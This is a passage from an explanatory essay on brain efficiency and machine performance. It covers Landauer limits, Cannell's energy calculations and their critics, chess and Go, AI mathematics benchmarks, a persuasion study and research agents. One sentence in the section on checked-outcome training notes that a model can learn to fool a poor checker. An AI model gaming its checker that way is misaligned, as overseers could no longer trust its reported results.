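The answer also depends on how many operations the brain performs, which nobody can measure directly. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes mainly from counting synapses and spikes. Among other checks, he considered an artificial network that recognises objects in photographs about as well as trained people do, using a billion operations per picture. At ten pictures a second, that is 10^10 FLOP/s. He supposed that this matched the work of about 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, and that vision as good as a person's would take a hundred times as much computation. These assumptions give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Others gave from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, and Carlsmith described some of his inputs as made up. The result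 is weak evidence that the range from synapses isn't far too low.

Landauer's principle implies that the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second at body temperature, so a brain that worked like an ordinary computer could perform no more than roughly that many operations a second. This is one reason Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Wolpert accepted the calculation as a first rough bound but said that a rigorous version would need a large research project.

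Carlsmith's range is an estimate of how much computing power is enough to match people at their tasks, not a measurement of the useful work the brain does, and the two could differ greatly. He illustrates this with the V100, a graphics processor with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 operations a second, 200,000 times what the chip can do. Neuroscientists who count synaptic events could be making a similar mistake. In some recordings, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons follows only about ten independent patterns, perhaps because many unreliable cells together represent one quantity.

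How efficient the brain appears depends heavily on the task. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a person who takes ten minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper uses 6 × 10^17 operations to do what a chip does in one. The brain compares far better with a chip at recognising a face in a crowd.

### Cannell's calculation

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that Landauer's formula greatly understates the energy that a practical computer needs. He first considers reliability. A switch holds its state behind an energy barrier, and random heat sometimes knocks it over. In a simple model, the barrier needed to keep the chance of an error down to *p* is

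$$E = k T \ln \frac{1}{p}$$

If the chance of error *p* is one half, this energy equals the Landauer limit, but a switch that is wrong half the time is useless. At 0.1 electronvolts and body temperature, heat causes an error in about one switching operation in 40. At 1 electronvolt, the rate is about one in 10^16. A large chip performs more than 10^18 switching operations a second, so even that rate would produce hundreds of errors each second. Cannell gives a much lower error rate for 1 electronvolt, one in 10^25, but by this formula that rate would take about 1.5 electronvolts. The difference matters little, because the energy rises only with the logarithm of the reliability. He settles on roughly 1 electronvolt for a reliable bit, about 50 times the Landauer limit.

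Next he considers wires. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. Each tile has to pass the bit to the next one, and he argues that each handover dissipates the energy of a bit. At 1 electronvolt per nanometre, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules, close to what engineers measure in real chips. If the brain has a billion metres of axons and dendrites, each carrying about 10 bits a second, signalling takes at least

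$$10 \times 10^{18}\ \text{nm} \times 10^{-19}\ \text{J/nm} = 1\ \text{watt}$$

He thinks the figure could fall to about 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors.

Finally, Cannell considers the synapses, which he thinks do the equivalent of analog multiplication. An analog device represents a value by the number of charged particles that cross it, and that number fluctuates at random by about its square root. To distinguish 256 levels (8-bit precision), the fluctuation must be smaller than one part in 256, which takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell uses about 100,000, at about 0.1 electronvolts each, and notes that roughly this many ions cross the receiving cell's membrane when a typical synapse passes on a signal. One operation then needs about 1.6 × 10^−15 joules, so at 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second the synapses need about 0.16 to 1.6 watts.

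Adding the wires and synapses gives a minimum of about a watt or two. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. By the same reasoning, the graphics processors of 2021 used 10 to 100 times their minimum energy, because they moved a few hundred electrons to flip a transistor when one might have been enough.

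The table shows how much the conclusion depends on what a synaptic operation must involve. Every row assumes 20 watts and 10^15 operations a second, and leaves out the wires.

| Assumed requirement for one operation | Minimum energy (joules) | Brain's use as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erase 1 bit | 3 × 10^−21 | 7 million |
| Erase two 8-bit inputs | 5 × 10^−20 | 400,000 |
| Erase 512 bits, as in existing digital multipliers | 1.5 × 10^−18 | 13,000 |
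| Move 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts | 1.6 × 10^−15 | 12 |

Cannell's minimum also depends on how precise synapses are. He cites measurements that put their average precision near 5 bits, or 32 levels. Distinguishing 32 levels takes only about 1,000 particles, so his minimum for the synapses would fall by a factor of 64. He replies that the most precise synapses dominate the total because each extra bit of precision quadruples the energy. But if 5 bits were typical, his total minimum would be almost entirely the watt he allows for wires.

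### The objections

In 2023 Cannell used this result to dispute Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, challenges each part of the calculation.

DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but points out that a computer doesn't have to lose that energy when it erases the bit. A car with regenerative braking can travel fast without turning all its kinetic energy into heat when it stops. Similarly, a circuit could in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, and only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit is.

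Multiplication does not have to be analog either. Two 8-bit inputs contain 16 bits, and erasing them at the Landauer limit takes about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell's analog synapse. The 0.32 figure leaves out the intermediate steps, but even the 512 erasures in Carlsmith's example would need only about 10 electronvolts. Cannell answered that a real digital multiplier contains thousands of switches and wires, each of which uses far more than the Landauer limit. He thinks digital and analog multipliers need about the same energy at around 8 bits.

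Another critic, commenting online on Cannell's claims, doubted that a synapse could be anywhere near a physical limit. A spike releases about 10,000 molecules of transmitter at a synapse and sends thousands of ions through membranes, and the cell then has to pump them all back. Cannell replied that the synapse does much more than pass on a yes or no, since it stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it as the brain learns. The critic answered that this didn't explain why the job needs so many molecules. Wolpert's view is closer to the critic's. He told Open Philanthropy that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, use about 100 times the Landauer limit. He expected neurons to be much less efficient because they use such complicated machinery to send one bit along an axon, but he said he didn't know.

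The dispute about wires was the most technical. Moving information has no minimum energy, DaemonicSigil argued, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, made the same point in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), and explained why real wires nevertheless use so much energy. To send a bit, a chip raises the voltage of a whole wire, which takes an energy of about

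$$E = C V^2$$

where *C* is the wire's capacitance, the charge it needs per volt, and *V* is the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about half a volt to switch reliably. The wire itself would need less than a thousandth of a volt to carry a signal that stands out from the noise. Since engineers use the same voltage for both, wires use roughly a million times more energy than they have to.

If Byrnes is right, Cannell's figure matches real chips because of the voltage that transistors need, not because of tiles an electron's wavelength long. Byrnes lists several ways to close the gap, such as tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor, or mechanical switches that respond to much smaller voltages. Researchers have built some of these in the lab, but he doesn't expect chip factories to adopt them soon. Neurons probably face a similar mismatch, because the channels in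 their membranes also need voltage changes of tens of millivolts to open.

Ordinary cables show that Cannell's figure of 10^−19 joules per nanometre is not a physical limit for every wire. At that figure, sending a billion bits a second through 100 metres of wire would take 10 watts, but office network cables do it with a signal of less than a tenth of a watt. One participant in the debate worked through the specifications of a commercial coaxial cable, which has one conductor inside another, and found that it also used less energy than Cannell's figure. These cables are far too thick to use inside a chip, so they leave open whether the microscopic wires in chips and brains can do much better in practice.

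Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which discard the energy of each bit as they compute, and that both brains and current chips work this way. He agreed that he should say so more carefully. He also argued that he didn't need to rule out every future technology to answer Yudkowsky, who in his view had predicted that an AI running on ordinary chips would rapidly improve itself. He compared his argument to calculating that a particular bomb test won't ignite the atmosphere, which doesn't require proving that nothing ever could.

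A reversible computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle escape the limit. Wolpert doubts that this saves anything, because the machine has to store enough information to undo its steps and must erase all of it before the next task. Charles Bennett of IBM described a way around most of this problem in 1973. The machine copies its answer and then runs the computation backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing any bits. Only the input and the answer remain to be erased, and in a long computation these are a tiny part of the total. But running backwards takes extra time, and noise builds up in a machine that never discards anything. Nobody has built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips.

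Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't judge it himself, so in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) he offered money for serious engagement with its technical claims, whichever side it favoured. The post drew more than 100 comments, and in July 2023 he named four winners, including Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and the participant who had analysed the coaxial cable. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, but the debate made him much more sceptical. He now thought the model of wires as rows of tiles was probably invalid, though he still considered Cannell's points about design tradeoffs in brains and chips sensible. He described himself as a layman, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the arguments that caused it.

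Given those arguments, Cannell can support only the weaker conclusion that the brain may be near the limit of what engineers can do with familiar kinds of hardware. That conclusion depends on other kinds being hard to build, and no law of physics guarantees that they will stay that way.

### The brain and a chip in 2026

Nvidia's B200 graphics processor, which many AI data centres use in 2026, can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. It uses about 1,000 watts and has 192 gigabytes of fast memory. The table compares it with the brain, using Carlsmith's estimates for the brain's operations and Cannell's for its memory.

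| | Human brain | One B200 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | About 1,000 watts |
| Operations a second | 10^15 (range 10^13 to 10^17) | 5 × 10^15 |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10^13 (range 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15) | 5 × 10^12 |
| Memory | About 10^15 bits | 1.5 × 10^12 bits |
| Fastest switching | Hundreds of times a second | About 2 billion times a second |

At the middle of Carlsmith's range, the brain performs about ten times as many operations per joule as the B200. The chip is ten times more efficient at the bottom of the range, and the brain is a thousand times more efficient at the top. Newer chips do more per joule, but the uncertainty about the brain's efficiency is much larger than the difference between one generation of chips and the next.

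The chip uses about 2 × 10^−13 joules per operation, some 70 million times the Landauer limit. This agrees with Wolpert's estimate that silicon computers are seven or eight orders of magnitude above the limit. Chips could therefore become far more efficient before reaching a fundamental limit, even if conventional designs can't achieve most of that improvement.

The brain's clearest advantage is memory. Storing as many bits as its synapses do would take about 650 of these chips, only somewhat fewer than the roughly 1,000 that Cannell estimated for 2021 chips. Together they would use about 650 kilowatts. They would also have enough computing power for more than 3,000 brains, if each performs 10^15 operations a second, so running only one would leave most of that power unused.

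Getting data out of memory is another bottleneck for a GPU, though not for a brain. A B200 can read about 8 trillion bytes a second, enough to go through its whole memory about 40 times a second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to use each 8-bit weight about 600 times per fetch. Companies that run language models manage this by answering many users at once, so that one read from memory serves all of them.

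The chip is much faster than the brain. The brain's slowness may be a sensible way for an animal to save energy, but a company that wants an answer sooner can choose to use more energy.

### Whether efficiency limits ability

A machine that is less efficient than the brain can still do more by using more power. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared birds with aeroplanes. Birds fly a long way on each calorie, but aeroplanes burn cheap fuel and get from New York to London much sooner. Brains evolved when calories were scarce, whereas someone today can run a 200-watt graphics processor at home for a few cents an hour. The 200-megawatt data centre in Legg's comparison draws ten million times as much power as a brain.

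An entrant in the prize contest calculated that if a machine as capable as a person needed 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, its electricity would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is less than any legal minimum wage in the United States. The entrant also argued that the brain's efficiency doesn't limit how capable brains could become. If engineers could grow nerve tissue in vats, they could make each brain much larger than a person can carry and cool it with cold water. Cannell replied that such brains would take too long to train.

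Cannell agreed that electricity is cheap but pointed to the added cost of cooling and hardware. At his 2022 figure of about a kilowatt for each artificial mind, power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year, and renting the hardware would cost about $5,000 with consumer chips or $20,000 or more with data-centre chips. On those figures, the machine had little or no cost advantage over low-paid workers and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. When a critic said that $2,000 a year was nothing, Cannell accepted that energy probably wouldn't be the main constraint on early human-level AI. He expected it to matter more later, as chips became cheaper and better designs became harder to find.

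These estimates are for a mind no better than a person's. If a machine could do work that no person can, its owners might pay far more than a person's salary for it, and its running costs would determine how widely people used it.

Moving data is a more serious problem than the price of electricity. Cannell estimates that fetching a brain's worth of weights 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts for a single copy. If 1,000 copies share each fetch, the power falls to 300 watts per copy, which is within the one kilowatt he allows. But copies can share fetches only if they run together and use the same weights. An artificial mind that kept learning on its own would gradually acquire different weights and would then need its own fetches.

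Engineers could avoid most of the energy used to move data by doing the arithmetic inside the memory, as synapses do. The machine would then have to send only the neurons' outputs between chips, which is about 10^11 bits per step if there is one output for every 10,000 weights. Cannell cites an optical link that uses about 5 trillionths of a joule per bit. At that rate, sending each output to one other chip 100 times a second would take 50 watts, and even sending each to ten chips would take only 500 watts. The large amount of energy used to move data thus comes largely from how engineers build machines today, not simply from making a machine larger than a brain.

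The brain's hardware could be efficient even if its methods are not. Another commenter on Cannell's essay gave the example of calculating a sine. A computer that has to answer in two steps needs an enormous table of stored answers. With 200 steps, it can use a short formula and needs almost no table. Since a brain has time for so few steps, it may have to rely on stored patterns where a faster machine would calculate. Cannell replied that fetching data from a distance is inefficient, which favours methods that use a lot of memory close at hand. He has good evidence for this in vision, but much less for long chains of reasoning, such as mathematical proofs, because people haven't had long to evolve a good way of doing them.

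Efficiency matters most for the total amount of thinking a planet can support. Eight billion brains use about 160 gigawatts, roughly a twentieth of the world's electricity supply. Matching them with machines that use 200 watts each, as the B200 would at the middle of Carlsmith's range, would take about half the world's electricity. At Cannell's kilowatt each, it would take more than twice what the world now generates. In 2023 he calculated that the world's power supply, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million artificial minds at 20 kilowatts each. He added that chips would run out long before power, since Nvidia then made a few hundred thousand high-end processors a year, though it has since raised its output to millions. A single system that outperforms any one person needs only a tiny fraction of the world's power. A 200-megawatt data centre could run 10,000 minds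 at 20 kilowatts each, or one much larger mind if its owners knew how to build it.

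## What machine performance shows about the human level

A data centre has enough power to run a mind much larger than a brain, but that matters only if someone knows how to build one. The performance of existing machines is the most direct evidence of whether anyone does. If human intelligence is near a maximum, machines should improve more slowly as they approach it, whereas they should pass it without slowing down if much greater intelligence is possible.

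### Chess and Go

In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first to compete in human chess tournaments, where it played at about the level of an ordinary club player. Bell Labs' machine Belle reached master level in 1983, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs took 30 years to get from club player to champion.

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to win this share of the points between them:

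$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

The chess program Mac Hack was rated about 1,500 and Kasparov about 2,800. The best programs are now rated around 3,600, although these ratings come mostly from games between programs and are only roughly comparable with human ratings. With a 700-point gap, a human champion could expect fewer than two points from 100 games. Programs gained roughly 40 points a year before 1997 and nearly 30 a year since, and did not stall when they reached the champion's level.

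Go programs were poor for decades and then improved quickly. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, beat a leading program after letting it place 29 extra stones at the start. By about 2012 the best programs could match strong amateurs. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

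Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It began with random moves, and after about a day and a half of self-play it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

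The gap between a club player and a champion, which looks wide to people, only reflects how much human players differ. Neither game gets harder at the champion's level. Both games suit machines unusually well, though, because the rules are fixed, a computer can play millions of games with little computing power, and every game has a clear result.

A program can also be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that a person would not. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. He used a trick that another program had discovered by playing KataGo repeatedly.

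### Why human text might hold machines back

Language models learn mainly by predicting human writing, which has no winner or loser. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token *x* a probability *q*(*x*). If people actually write that token with probability *p*(*x*), the model's average penalty is

$$-\sum_x p(x) \ln q(x)$$

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who write about some question make the same mistake, and the rest get it right. A model that reproduces this split has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that knows better, and gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent, has a penalty of about 3.2. Training therefore pushes the model towards what people write, even when it is false. On this argument, a perfect predictor of human text would be about as good as the people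 who wrote it.

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone who has just multiplied 53 by 61 can easily write that the factors of 3,233 are 53 and 61, but a model predicting those two numbers must work them out. Yudkowsky has used this kind of example to argue that learning to predict human text does not limit a model to human-level ability. In practice, such passages are rare enough that a model can fail on them with little penalty.

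Learning from checked outcomes offers a clearer way past the ceiling. The model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks each attempt by running the code or verifying the proof, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, whether or not a person would have thought of them. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human expert would choose about one time in 10,000, because it had learned from self-play that the move was good.

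This method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in every 100 attempts, 500 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance of a success in 500 is only 0.05 per cent, so the model will almost certainly learn nothing. The method also needs a reliable checker, since a model can learn to fool a poor one.

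Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. They think that going from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably require data that people did not write. They warn that training today's models on their own output can make them worse, but suggest that simulations and interactive environments could supply better data. They also point out that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, and that even in chess, the major gains came from better ways of choosing which moves to examine.

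If this account is right, machines should overtake people sooner on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on tasks where only an expert can judge the work.

### Two tests that machines have nearly finished

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote for the research group Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and some could take an expert weeks to solve. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a score of 98 per cent for a new model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

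The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in June 2026. The new set has 43 problems instead of 50, so 98 per cent means that Astra solved all but one. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, so confidence in the result depends partly on trusting that the company kept them out of training.

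ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player can understand something unfamiliar. It comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. Each environment is a small turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. People can solve all the environments.

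According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on this test with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a second harness that uses features OpenAI designed. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard one lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The second also carries the model's hidden reasoning from each step to the next and compresses the record when it gets long.

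Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off, but 62.7 per cent in the standard harness at full effort. The article also corrects a comparison that many news reports made, including TNW's own, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent.

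The lower score is the right one for comparing companies' models, because all of them can use the standard harness. The higher score is probably a fairer comparison with a person, who can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize partly disagrees, since it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

In OpenAI's harness at full effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. But the baseline reflects ordinary people, not expert players, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

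Astra's most accurate run cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, and calculates that the energy a player's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

### New mathematics

Astra may have seen some test problems before, but nobody could have trained a model on solutions to problems that were still unsolved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

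Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed some success on about 9 per cent of them. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

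One of those results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in a strip where one coordinate, the real part, is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859, says that they all lie on the middle line, at 1/2. Earlier work had excluded only a sliver at each edge, which narrows farther along the strip. The model proved in 199 pages that the strip has no zeros beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8. Leech and colleagues describe the proof as mostly making two existing methods work together, but they also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without the full hypothesis.

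OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2 per cent of the total, but the true share with errors may be higher, because experts had only begun to read the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

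Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the code proves the statement people care about. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different route from the written proof.

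On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain puzzles with *n* yes-or-no choices must take exponentially many steps to solve. If checking confirms the disproof, there are faster methods that most experts thought impossible, though they may still be too slow to help in practice. Another is that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound.

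On 10 November, five outside physicists said they were satisfied with the Yang-Mills result after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof extends work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. He thinks the harder half of the problem is still far from solved.

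Witten's remark suggests that the model did work excellent specialists could have done, but across far more fields than any person could master and in much less time. Its reliance on human ideas fits that reading. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

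Progress was nevertheless very fast. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, with some human prompting, and thought at least five of its answers were likely correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Eight months later OpenAI was publishing results on hundreds of problems.

### Persuasion

Success at persuasion can't be checked mechanically, so it is a useful test of whether machines can surpass people outside mathematics and games. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments by researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it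 again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
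| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI was still ahead. In a separate experiment, participants could give up to £1 of real money to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, raised the average donation by 21.3p, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6p.

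The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. On this evidence, the AI was no better than a top debater at choosing what to say in 50 words, but it could say much more in the time available.

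When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The conversations were also in writing and between strangers, without voices, faces or existing trust. A salesperson who meets customers in person might do better.

### Research without an answer key

The strongest recent evidence that machines still fall short of people comes from open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are systems that plan and carry out work on a computer, on the research questions of two papers about AI. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had one question, six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and access to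 the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

The agents did all the engineering without help, although most of the people Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty software and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

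The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early attempts. The agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, and when one failed they moved on to something narrower. One agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days defending the conclusion that no solution existed. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

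Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and found most of the same faults. Sol had the opposite problem with its budget, spending it all in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. The agents also had to write a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. They used older models than the one that produced the October mathematics, so newer systems might do better. But the difference between the tasks probably matters too, because a proof is either right or wrong, whereas no program can determine whether an experiment is worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide this missing check and let models train on research as they do on mathematics. Their own AI reviewers rejected every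 version of papers that deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

OpenAI's own account of its progress, *Research acceleration* (2026), also leaves the most open-ended decisions to people. It describes systems that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People also matter after a proof is finished. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, outside researchers noticed in December that one of OpenAI's proofs contained a result about the limits of computing circuits that was broader than the problem the model had been working on. The human role in choosing problems may be shrinking, though. Infobae reports that some mathematicians told Scientific American that a few of the October questions were so specialised that the model had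 probably thought of them itself.

### Physical skills

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. One reason may be that the ability to move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the ability to do algebra has had very little time to evolve. Another is a shortage of data, because people have written trillions of words but left no similar record of physical experience, such as what their fingers felt as they buttoned a shirt.

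Robots also have to practise in real time. If each attempt takes a minute, one robot working day and night would need more than nine years to make 4.9 million attempts, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. A thousand robots could do it in less than four days, but someone would have to build and repair them.

Simulation helps train robots when the physics is simple. In 2023 a University of Zurich drone trained mostly in simulation won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Soft, slippery or crowded objects are much harder to simulate. Table tennis lies somewhere between the two in difficulty, and DeepMind's 2024 robot beat every beginner it played and lost to every advanced player. This pattern suggests that robots are held back more by a lack of practice than by a limit at the human level.

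### The words a child hears

People learn language from far less text than machines do. Suppose a child hears 15,000 words a day, which is a generous estimate. By the age of 18, that comes to

$$15{,}000 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 100\ \text{million words}$$

Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to read them all.

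The comparison leaves out everything a child learns from other senses. Cannell estimates that the eyes send the brain about 500,000 bits of compressed information a second. That adds up to about 2 × 10^14 bits by age 18 for someone awake 16 hours a day. If each of the model's tokens carries 17 bits, enough to distinguish about 130,000 possible tokens, its training data contained about 2.6 × 10^14 bits. By this count, the child and the model received about the same amount of data.

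But sight can't explain most of the difference, because children who are born blind learn to speak and reason well. Touch may matter more, and so may the child's freedom to choose what to try and whom to ask, which a model doesn't have in ordinary training.

Children also start with structure that evolution provided. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits (3 billion letters at 2 bits each), while the brain's synapses can store about 10^15, so genes can't contain much detailed knowledge. They must supply mainly a rough plan for the brain and good rules for learning. If so, the gap in words between children and language models is evidence that much better learning methods than today's are possible, and engineers might find them too.

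The two learners also end up knowing different things. The model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law and medicine, which no child can do. A model that is inefficient in its initial training can still learn some later tasks quickly. After its enormous training, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person to learn games that were new to both.

### Where this leaves the four views

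Machine performance counts most against the view that no mind could be much smarter than a human. Chess and Go show that human champions can be far below what is possible on a single task. Pinker could treat game programs as gadgets for particular jobs, but it is harder to say the same of one model that proves theorems in number theory, geometry and computer science. Arle's claim that AI is near a limit is hard to reconcile with the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent under the same harness. The evidence is less of a problem for Deutsch, because he expects machines to differ from people only in speed and memory, and the persuasion study found a difference of that kind.

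These results remove some of the support for the view that living cells do something machines can't. Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines could not master conversation, which is hard to reconcile with machines that change people's minds more effectively than champion debaters. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could still reply that the ARC games allow only a fixed set of actions. Machine proofs in Lean don't refute Lucas and Penrose, because every Lean proof is inside a formal system and Gödel's theorem concerns what such a system can't prove. But the proofs do make whatever advantage Lucas and Penrose claim for mathematicians less important in practice. The results don't affect Searle's and Seth's arguments about understanding and consciousness.

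The high scores are weak evidence against the view that the brain is near the best practical design, because the machines used far more energy. The cost of the ARC games and the number of words in Llama's training fit that view well. The main evidence against it is Astra's small number of actions, which suggests that a trained machine can learn new tasks from less experience than a person needs.

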